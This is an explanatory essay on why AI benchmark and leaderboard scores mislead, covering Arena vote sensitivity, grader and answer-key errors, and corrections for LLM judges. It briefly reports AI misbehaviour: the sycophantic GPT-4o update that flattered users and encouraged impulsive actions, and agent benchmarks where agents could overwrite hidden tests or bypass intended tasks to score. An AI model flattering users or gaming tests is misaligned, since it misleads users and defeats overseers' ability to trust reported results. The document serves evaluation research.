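Huang and colleagues chose the most influential votes to remove, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly reflects how close the top two models were. The same method changed the top team in an NBA ranking by removing only 17 of 109,892 games, even though nobody doubts who won each game. Readers who checked the intervals would usually have treated such close rivals as tied anyway. But Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where the intervals identified a single leader and removing a small share of the votes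 ended its sole lead.

MT-bench, a smaller test with 80 written questions and expert judges, was much more stable. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the better questions and judges explain the stability. But MT-bench also had only six models, so its top two may have been further apart.

### How the leaderboard works now

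Arena has since made ties easier to see by giving each model a range of possible ranks as well as a single position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. In September 2026, the leading model's interval ran from 1502 to 1512 and the second model's from 1501 to 1509, so either could have been first.

Other changes affect which votes count and how much. In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to pairs of models that are rarely compared, which widened the intervals and produced more ties. In September 2025, it began filtering out people with abnormal voting patterns and added a "preliminary" label for models it had tested before release. The label stays until the model has received enough new votes, which addresses the part of the gain from private testing that is due to luck.

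The rules still allow a developer to test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the weaker ones. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets no fixed cap. If a model is rated before its public release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one rated.

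Arena measures more than preference. Since July 2026, readers have been able to choose a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, though it is not the default, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*. In October, the company added an index of unauthorised actions and deception by AI agents, according to its *Product Changelog*.

Arena has a commercial interest in its relations with developers. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service earns revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Outsiders can check the public ranking software and part of the voting data, but they cannot see the scores that developers chose not to publish.

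### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can also train a model directly on users' approval. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

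OpenAI had seen little sign of trouble in its tests before release. Its offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, "generally looked good". It had also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users seemed to like the new version, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

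Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and the company had no release test for it. Managers had to choose between these impressions and the favourable results, and they released the update because users had liked it, which OpenAI now says was the wrong decision.

The update also used the same kind of approval to train the model, adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT to its reinforcement learning. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but users can also prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that removed only the reward based on ratings.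 OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the mistake as focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

Approval can rise while quality falls. Suppose that in 10% of questions to the bookkeeping firm's model, customers hope to deduct an expense that the law does not allow. The old model correctly answers no, and 40% of these customers give it a thumbs-up. A new model answers yes, and 90% approve. On all other questions, both models are equally accurate and 80% of customers approve. Overall approval rises from 76% to 81%, while the share of correct answers falls by 10 points. With 20,000 ratings for each model, the 95% interval for the rise in approval is about 4.2 to 5.8 points.

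OpenAI published no approval rates, sample sizes or intervals for its own test, so nobody outside the company can tell how much users' approval rose or whether the rise was larger than sampling error. The episode is evidence that OpenAI relied on the wrong measure, but it doesn't show that a precisely measured gain turned out to be false.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests looked good.

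## Errors in the software and answer keys that mark the test

A benchmark with an answer key doesn't depend on users' tastes, but the key can be wrong, and so can the program that reads each answer and compares it with the key.

### From prompt to mark

Suppose one of the bookkeeping firm's test questions asks how much sales tax a shop owes, and the correct answer is £1,212.50. The model can work this out and still get no mark, because there are six places where an error can enter:

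1. The prompt may not ask for the answer in the form the harness expects, so the model writes a paragraph when the harness needs a bare figure.
2. The stop rule tells the harness where to end the reply. If it ends at the first full stop, only "£1,212" is left.
3. A limit on time, memory or length may cut the model off before it reaches the answer.
4. The extraction step may pick out the wrong text. A harness that takes the last figure in "£1,212.50, due by 7 May 2026" gets 2026.
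5. The comparison may treat "1,212.50" and "1212.5" as different answers.
6. The key may be wrong, for instance because its author used an old tax rate.

Faults like these are common on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a popular test with four-choice questions in 57 subjects. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 answered in whole sentences until researchers added "Answer with only a single letter" to the prompt. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the harness stopped every reply after 16 tokens, which cut off some wordy models before they named a letter. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives an example of a faulty comparison, in which a grader rejects "4.00" because the key holds "4".

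The harness also needs a rule for answers it cannot parse. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests what models know about the foundations of early reading. On its English multiple-choice questions, the harness could parse only 97 of 137 answers from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and 52 of those were correct. The same replies score 53.6% if the unparsed answers are left out and 38.0% if they are counted as wrong. When another language model read the remaining 40 answers, 15 proved correct, which makes the score 48.9%.

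### Two equally able models

If a harness misreads a share e of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the earlier formula for SWE-bench scores, with a for the share of items the model really gets right, simplifies to

score = a(1 − e)

Suppose a model answers 80% of 10,000 items correctly, but the harness misreads 10% of those correct answers and marks them wrong. The model scores 72%, with a 95% interval of 0.9 points on each side. A second, equally able model writes its answers in a form that the harness misreads only 2% of the time, so it scores 78.4%. The gap is 6.4 points, plus or minus 1.2 if the two scores are treated as independent. This is more than ten standard errors, too large to be explained by chance, but it comes entirely from the harness's errors.

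A slightly weaker model could score higher than the first. If it answered 75% of the questions correctly and the harness misread 2% of those correct answers, it would score 73.5%, a statistically significant lead over the first model. If the harness had instead misread 10% of every model's correct answers, the ranking would have been right, although each gap would have been a tenth too small.

### One model with three MMLU scores

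In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how its staff ran the same models through three programs for MMLU:

| Model | Original program | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
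|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The programs used slightly different prompts and also had different rules for deciding what a model had answered. The original program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. HELM took whatever the model was most likely to write next, so a model that would have written "Zygote" got no mark even if it gave the correct letter a higher probability than the other three. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of the letter and its text.

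Three programs that mark MMLU gave LLaMA-65B scores that differ by up to 14.9 points. The test has about 14,000 questions, so the interval on each score extends only 0.8 points on each side. LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B under two of the programs and trailed it under the third.

The error was to compare scores from different programs because they were all called MMLU scores. None of the three rules is plainly wrong. The original rule helps weak models by excluding every reply except the four letters, while HELM's also tests whether the model can follow the format. EleutherAI later changed its harness to match the original program.

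### Full stops and line breaks

DROP, the reading test on which Miller found a large clustering effect, had clearer faults. Soon after Hugging Face added it to the leaderboard in 2023, most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the other tests. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* traced the low scores to two processing steps.

One piece of marking software converted numbers to a standard form, so that "10" became "10.0". The conversion failed when a line break followed the number, so if a model wrote "10" and continued on a new line, its answer could not match a key of "10.0".

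The other was the stop rule, which ended each reply at the first full stop. It cut an answer of 12.25 to 12, and none of the five models studied closely got a single decimal answer right. The rule also hurt models that copied the layout of the examples in the prompt. They gave a short answer without a full stop and then started another passage, so the grader compared the key with the answer plus a sentence of irrelevant text.

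Cutting the saved replies at the first line break made the DROP scores consistent with the models' other results but couldn't restore the missing decimals. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half the examples, so it removed DROP from the leaderboard instead. EleutherAI's harness had followed the test's official code closely, so the faults had been in the benchmark from the start.

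### Did GPT-4 get worse at programming?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). For the programming test, they gave each version 50 easy problems with an instruction to write only code, then submitted the replies unchanged to the automatic judge on the website the problems came from. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10%.

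The June version had begun to enclose its code in triple backticks, which chat programs use to display code in a box. The backticks are not valid Python, so the judge rejected working programs. When the researchers removed all text that wasn't code, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%.

If the scores are treated as independent, the original result was a fall of 42 points, plus or minus 16, and the corrected result was a rise of 18 points, plus or minus 19. The first interval excludes zero by a wide margin, yet it supports the wrong conclusion about GPT-4's ability to program. The second interval only just includes zero.

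Chen and colleagues still regard the extra marks as a fault in the model, because it ignored an instruction. The relevant figure was 10% for a company that fed GPT-4's replies straight into other software, and 70% for a programmer who copied the code out of a chat window.

A formatting problem in the same study made the newer version look better. GPT-4's score on a test that required searching Wikipedia rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. Chen and colleagues show a March reply in which the model had found the correct answer, but the search program reported an error because the reply was not in the required format.

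### 3,751 models rescored

In July 2024, a user of the leaderboard asked in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* why Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then one of the strongest open models, scored only 2.72 out of 100 on hard mathematics problems. With 1,324 problems, the confidence interval extends 0.9 points on each side, and every score in that range is implausibly low for this model.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes faults in the math grader that the company replaced in February 2025. The old grader accepted an answer only if it came in the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Even when answers followed this format, it failed on many of them. For example, it could not read "(23)" or "100%", and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

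Regrading all 3,751 models with the new program, Math-Verify, raised the average score by 4.66 points, or 61 problems. The sampling interval on this test extends at most 2.7 points on each side. The increase varied widely between developers. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because DeepSeek's models usually put the answer in a box, where the old program couldn't find it. By the formula above, a score that triples means that the old grader had rejected two thirds of the correct answers. Some models rose 200 or more places in the ranking.

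A more tolerant grader can also accept wrong answers, and Hugging Face does not report how often this happens. Its table of repaired examples shows the new program reading a boxed 41 as 4. That may be only a typo in the table, but a new grader needs the same checks as the old one.

### Graders for agents

An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run programs or edit files. As with bug fixes, an agent may have many correct ways to do a task, and the result is often a changed file or database instead of a short answer.

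CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. In late 2025, its makers at Princeton gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 42%. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, they report that the score rose to 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model with a different scaffold, the part of the harness that supplies an agent's tools and instructions. Correcting nine tasks raised the score to 95%, with two failures left.

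Two failures make up 5% of the test, so it has about 40 tasks, and the confidence interval around 78% extends roughly 13 points on each side. Correcting the grading changed the score by 17 points, which is more than that margin.

To allow for small numerical differences, the test's makers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around the results. But some programs gave exactly the same result all three times, which made the interval zero points wide, so an agent failed if its answer differed even in the last decimal place. The usual confidence interval formula has the same weakness at a score of 100%. Other tasks had instructions with more than one valid reading, and one task had become impossible because a data set had disappeared from the internet.

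These errors were barely noticeable when the Princeton team built CORE-Bench, because the best agent scored about 20%. Only a strong agent solves enough tasks in unexpected ways to expose them.

The change of scaffold is harder to classify as an error, because the 42% was a correct measurement of Opus 4.5 with the original scaffold. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the original scaffold than with the new one, so giving every model the same scaffold does not make a test neutral.

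### Full marks for doing nothing

Graders can also be too generous. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist and applies it to ten well-known agent benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill, or could not pass even with it. Seven also had graders that could mark a failure as a success or a success as a failure.

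τ-bench tests customer service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, and the grader checks this by confirming that the booking database hasn't changed. An agent that returns an empty reply to every customer also leaves the database unchanged, so it scores 38%, which is higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

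GPT-4o must therefore have completed some tasks that need action or explained some refusals, so its score does not show a lack of ability. But anyone who assumes that a useless agent would score zero will misread every result on this test.

Zhu and colleagues found large errors in both directions elsewhere:

- In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the hidden tests and score 100% without doing any of the work.
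- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, tried each program on different numbers but never on differently shaped data. This raised the share of programs counted as correct by about 31 points.
- OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks. In its section on the Chrome browser, websites had changed their layout since the test's release and broken 13 of 46 tasks. The paper estimates that this lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

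The last figure is probably a maximum. Of the 46 tasks, 13 (28%) were broken, and the agent would have lost 28% only if it could have completed all 13.

### When more memory raises the score

Agents also need computing power. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of Anthropic's attempts were failing for technical reasons, most of them unrelated to the model.

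The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down an attempt as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the official system allowed brief overruns. To measure the effect, Anthropic's engineers ran one Claude model on the same tasks at six settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict limit (p < 0.01).

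This gain came partly from fewer technical failures and partly from methods that the model could use only with more memory. Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount cut technical failures from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut technical failures by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. More than half of that rise must therefore have come from attempts that would not have crashed at the lower limit.

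On one statistical task, some models start by installing a large set of standard Python packages. Under a strict memory limit, the computer runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematical code themselves and succeed. A strict limit favors economical programming and a loose one favors good use of resources, so neither setting gives the one true score, and developers who use different settings are giving their models different tests.

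The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the developers document and match their setups. It also notes that the usual interval, which it puts at 1 to 2 points, excludes this effect. An interval that narrow can only describe repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. For new tasks of the same kind, the interval for a model that solves about 60% of them would extend 10 points on each side.

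Faults in the tasks had a larger effect than memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points. The order of the agents barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. This supports comparisons between strong and weak agents, but agents with similar ranks could still swap places at this level of correlation.

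### Wrong answers in the key

Even software without bugs will mark answers wrongly if the answer key is wrong. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) quotes an MMLU question that asks which of four events is a biotic factor (one involving living things) in the growth of a population. The key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, but the correct answer is a sudden reduction in food for animals.

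In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement between models to look for such errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they put 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the researchers could not settle the other six. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an answer that differed from both the models' answer and the key.

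Unanimous disagreement is therefore a reliable sign of a wrong key, but it misses many. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected the keys to 85 of the questions, and unanimous disagreement missed 51 of them (60%).

If unanimous disagreement finds 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 it found imply a total of roughly 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number is probably higher, because models are likely to detect the same errors that experts notice most easily. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMLU-Redux, gives a higher estimate of 6.49%, but that includes questions with unclear wording or options.

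Harder tests can have more errors because fewer people can check them. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 problems and removing 12. FutureHouse, a research organisation, judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, another difficult test, to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

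Errors can also spread from one benchmark to the next. MMLU-Pro was designed as a harder version of MMLU, with up to ten options per question instead of four. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that some of the added options, which a language model wrote, were as defensible as the official answer. A third benchmark, JudgeBench, includes some of the faulty questions from MMLU-Pro.

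### Why wrong keys matter more near 100%

Suppose that a share k of the keys on a four-choice test is wrong, that a model is right on a share a of all questions, and that its wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. It loses a mark when it is right and the key is wrong, and gains one when its own mistake happens to match the key's. Its score is then

score = a(1 − k) + (1 − a)k/3 = a − k(4a − 1)/3

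A model that guesses has a = 25% and loses nothing on average. A perfect model loses the full k. With 3% of the keys wrong, the results are:

| True accuracy | Score | Recorded mistakes that were correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.0% | 3% |
| 80% | 77.8% | 11% |
| 95% | 92.2% | 37% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 75% |

Wrong answer keys hardly matter for a model that answers 50% of the questions correctly. A model that answers 99% correctly scores only 96.0%, and three quarters of its recorded mistakes are really mistakes in the key. With 5,406 questions, the confidence interval around 96.0% extends 0.5 points on each side, about a sixth of the 3-point error caused by the wrong keys.

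Wrong answer keys also distort comparisons between strong models. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time is marked wrong only about twice as often as one that is right 99% of the time, even though it makes five times as many mistakes. A perfect model would score 97%. A model that scored higher would have to be matching some of the wrong keys, and a likely reason would be that it had memorised them.

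*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, each answered by ten people. Among questions that called for neither a number nor a yes or no, 34% had a disputed official answer, meaning one that few of the ten people had given. Among questions of this kind that every model failed, the share was 79%.

### Finding the faults

The most direct check is reading transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and how the harness marked it. A large fault shows up quickly. In the worked example, the model that scored 72% had 2,800 answers marked wrong, of which 800 were correct. A random sample of 20 transcripts from the 2,800 would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one of those 800. For the model with fewer misread answers, the chance of finding one would be 79% with 20 transcripts and 99% with 60. The reader should also sample answers marked correct,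 because a sample of failures would miss faults like the one on τ-bench, where the harness marked empty replies as correct.

Evaluators can also test the grader with answers whose marks they already know. The grader should accept the correct answer in every reasonable form, including "1,200" where the key holds "1200", and reject an empty reply, a wrong answer and a list of all possible answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver to prove that each agent task is possible. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, they noticed that agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack, and found that the agents could reach a supposedly protected server directly, without attacking anything.

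This check covers only the answers someone thought to try. CORE-Bench's developers didn't expect agents to find other valid methods, so they wouldn't have included any. The check also can't reveal a wrong key, because a working grader accepts the key's answer even when that answer is wrong.

When two programs mark the same saved replies, any disagreement comes from how they extract or compare answers, and a person needs to read only the answers on which they disagree. Running the model again in a second harness also tests the prompt, the stop rule and the limits. But two programs can share a fault. On DROP, EleutherAI's harness and the official code would have agreed closely because one was copied from the other.

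The usual way to find errors in an answer key is to start with the questions that most models fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked every multiple-choice question that no model or only one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys among the 25 in a high school statistics exam. Such questions may simply be hard, so someone has to look at each one. Automatic searches can produce many false alarms. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) searched Taiwanese exams for repeated questions whose official answers differed from year to year. Its program flagged 27 groups of questions, but only two were real conflicts. In 14 of the others, the questions referred to different pictures that the text did not include.

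*From Small to Large* (2026) used a more careful procedure on medical questions. A language model checked 612 answer keys without seeing the tested models' answers, and objected to 136 of them. The researchers had mixed in 60 questions that all 12 tested models had solved. A second reviewer, told to defend the keys, rejected 11 of the objections. Removing the other 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. Some of that rise was inevitable because most of the 612 questions were ones that at least some leading models had failed.

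Some harnesses are reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reported harness errors in only 5 of 58,752 attempts. Its score is unusually sensitive to such errors because a model passes a group of questions only if it succeeds 16 times in a row. At that rate, an error would affect about one group in 700. If the harness had marked 2% of correct answers wrong, a perfect model would have failed 28% of the groups.

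Repairs to a test's marking have to apply to every model. *The Shared Word* (2026), which tests models on Dutch word puzzles, found some valid alternatives to its key in the wrong answers of a few models. Accepting only those would have favoured the models whose answers had been read. There were 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to read, so the paper checked every one that had occurred at least six times, added the valid ones to the key and rescored every model. The correction of the CORE-Bench score from 78% to 95%, by contrast, relied on reading the answers of Opus 4.5 alone.

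Old scores may also need replacing after a repair. Since its 2026 release, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has used version numbers to show whether and how to replace them. If the first number changes, developers must run their models again because the tasks or computing resources have changed. If the second changes, only the grader is different, so they can regrade saved results. If the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

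## What the cases share and which errors an interval can include

The table compares the main cases from the previous sections. Unless otherwise noted, the interval column shows how far the usual 95% interval extends on each side of the score.

| Case | Sample | Interval | Error found | Direction | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccination, Delphi-Facebook survey | 250,000 people a week | 0.2 points | 17 points | Too high | Official count of doses |
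| ImageNet classifiers | 50,000 photographs | 0.3 points (best model) | About 3.6 points, cause unclear | Too high | New photographs |
| GSM8k, Yi-6B-Chat | 1,319 problems | 2.7 points | 8.0 points | Too high | New problems |
| GSM8k, GPT-4o | 1,319 problems | 1.4 points | 0.2 points, within sampling error | None detected | New problems |
| SWE-bench Verified, strict tests | 500 tasks | About 3.5 points | At most 6.6 to 12 points | Too low | Loosened tests |
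| SWE-bench Verified, weak tests | 500 tasks | About 3.5 points | 14.6 points on average | Too high | Stronger tests |
| GPT-5.4, forecast of calculator hacking | About 200,000 simulated replies | 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000 (whole range) | Forecast 1.7, actual rate 35.2 per 100,000 | Too low | Real traffic after release |
| SWE-bench Verified as a guide to mergeable patches | 500 tasks | 4.3 points | 24 points | Too high | Reviews by maintainers |
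| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Not published | None published | No common unit | Too favourable | Behaviour after release |
| MMLU, LLaMA-65B | About 14,000 questions | 0.8 points | 14.9 points between programs | Depends on the program | Three marking programs |
| Hard mathematics problems, 3,751 models | 1,324 problems | At most 2.7 points | 4.7 points on average | Too low | A new grader |

Every error expressed in percentage points is larger than the interval's margin, except the one for GPT-4o on school arithmetic. Memorised answers and weak tests raise scores, while strict tests and misread answers lower them, so readers cannot correct for all these errors by subtracting a few points from every score. Doing so would have made the mathematics scores less accurate.

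The table overstates how often large errors occur, because researchers tend to check tests that they already suspect. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) give a broader estimate in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, for which they had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault, such as contradictory instructions or a wrong answer key, in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are single numbers, and 42.2% in tests of safety and alignment.

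The agent made mistakes too. Reviewers checked 56 of its major findings by hand and fully agreed with 73%. Because the sample was small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from 60% to 83%. Even at 60%, about 15% of the tasks would have a major fault, if the rate in the 12 benchmarks the reviewers sampled also holds for the rest.

### Whether rankings survive

Defenders of benchmarks often accept that the scores are wrong but argue that the best model still comes first. Whether it does depends on how the errors differ between models:

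expected gap = (true score of A − true score of B) + (error in A's score − error in B's score)

If models A and B both score 5 points too high, the errors cancel in the difference between their scores. If A's score is 5 points too high and B's is 1 point too high, the difference is wrong by 4 points in A's favor, however many questions the test has. Pairing the two models' results on each question narrows the confidence interval around the difference but does not correct this error.

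The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has made the most developed case for rankings. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he lists the usual complaints, including that researchers may overfit to a test and that scores give a skewed picture of what models can do. In an essay of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he agrees with the critics but asks why the field progressed anyway. He answers that accuracy figures seldom carry over from one data set to another, while the order of the models often does.

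Image classification offers strong evidence that model rankings carry over between datasets. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely agree with those on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images meant to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, they got the same ranking as on ImageNet. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, every score fell but the order hardly changed. Outside image classification, repairing the faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 left the ranking of agents almost intact, and the Delphi-Facebook survey's ranking of the states was fairly accurate.

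Other cases contradict the defence. On GSM8k, Math-Shepherd led Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points, but it trailed by 7.0 on the newly written problems. That 9.4-point change has an interval of about ±4.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Stronger tests changed the rank of all 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, and a new grader moved some models 200 places on the mathematics test. LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B swapped places on MMLU when a different program scored the answers.

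In most of these cases, the error depended on something that differed between the models, such as their training data or how they wrote their answers. Image classifiers in the ImageNet era differed less in these ways, because they usually trained on the same photographs and chose from the same 1,000 labels. Hardt's essay draws a similar contrast with current language models, which developers train on large and often undisclosed collections of text, so a weaker model may score higher simply because its training included more preparation for the test. Hardt also warns that adding a few weak models to a ranking that combines many tasks can change the order at the top.

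Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove differences in how much the models had practised by training each of 61 models on a benchmark's own practice questions before testing it on that benchmark. They did this for 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after the extra training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of pairs before and 88% after.

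This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. The remedy is expensive, since the study needed 1,464 separately trained models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. The remedy also requires permission to train the model and at least 1,000 practice questions. It measures how good a model could become with training, whereas most customers use the model as they find it. Benchmarks that agree could still share a fault, such as giving the model information that real users would leave out.

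A correct ranking is enough for some decisions. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, distinguishes using a benchmark to guide research from using it to certify that a system is ready. A developer choosing between two training methods mainly needs to know which is better, and a wrong choice wastes some computing time. A regulator deciding whether to allow a medical chatbot needs to know how often it is wrong, because the best chatbot available may still be unsafe. For that decision, a measurement error shared by every model does as much harm as any other.

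### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

An evaluator can often estimate a systematic error by checking a sample of the marks. The estimate has its own sampling error, which the interval can then include.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm uses an LLM judge, a language model that acts as the grader, on 2,000 replies, and it accepts 70% of them. The firm's accountants mark another 200 replies that the judge has also marked. They find that the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 85% of wrong ones, so it accepts the other 15% of wrong answers. If θ is the true share of right answers, the judge should accept

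0.90θ + 0.15(1 − θ) = 0.15 + 0.75θ

Setting this equal to 0.70 gives θ = 0.55/0.75, or 73.3%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In general,

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

where p is the share of replies the judge accepts, s the share of right answers it accepts and t the share of wrong answers it rejects. If s and t add up to 1, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and no correction is possible.

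Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate in large samples. With n replies marked only by the judge and m marked by people too, it is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (θs(1 − s) + (1 − θ)t(1 − t))/m] / (s + t − 1)²

The first term covers the choice of replies for the judge, and the second covers the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Dividing by (s + t − 1)², which is 0.56 here, increases both terms.

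Chen, Lu and colleagues compare this correction with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's acceptance rate and subtracts the average amount by which the judge was more generous than people on the checked replies. A tuned version chooses how much weight to give the judge. Their formulas give these results for the firm:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval extends on each side |
|---|---|---|
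| Judge alone, 2,000 replies | 70.0% | 2.0 points |
| Accountants alone, 200 replies | 73.3% | 6.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 73.3% | 6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 73.3% | 5.1 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 73.3% | 4.4 points |

For simplicity, the table assumes that every method except the first gives exactly the true figure. The judge's own interval is by far the narrowest, and it misses that figure. The Rogan-Gladen interval is slightly wider than the one from the accountants' 200 marks alone, so in this example the firm would gain nothing from the judge. Judging more replies would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave the margin at 5.8 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that the tuned version reaches the lowest variance possible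 for this design.

The tuned method is worth about as much as 380 human marks, and the firm paid for 200. According to Hardt's essay, when a new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

The correction also depends on using the right error rates. If the judge has the same rates for two models, subtracting one acceptance rate from the other gives

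gap between accepted shares = (s + t − 1) × true gap

With the firm's rates, a true lead of 4 points appears as 3. The better model stays ahead, but the shared error shrinks the gap instead of cancelling out.

Hardt warns that LLM judges favour their own answers, so a judge's error rates may differ between models. Suppose the judge accepts 25% of wrong answers from a model of its own family, but the firm corrects that model's score using the 15% rate it measured on another model. A model that is right 73.3% of the time would then get a corrected score of 76.9%. To avoid this, the accountants have to mark replies from every model in the comparison. Their marks also need to be right, because the correction only estimates the score they would have given.

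### Judges and prompts that vary

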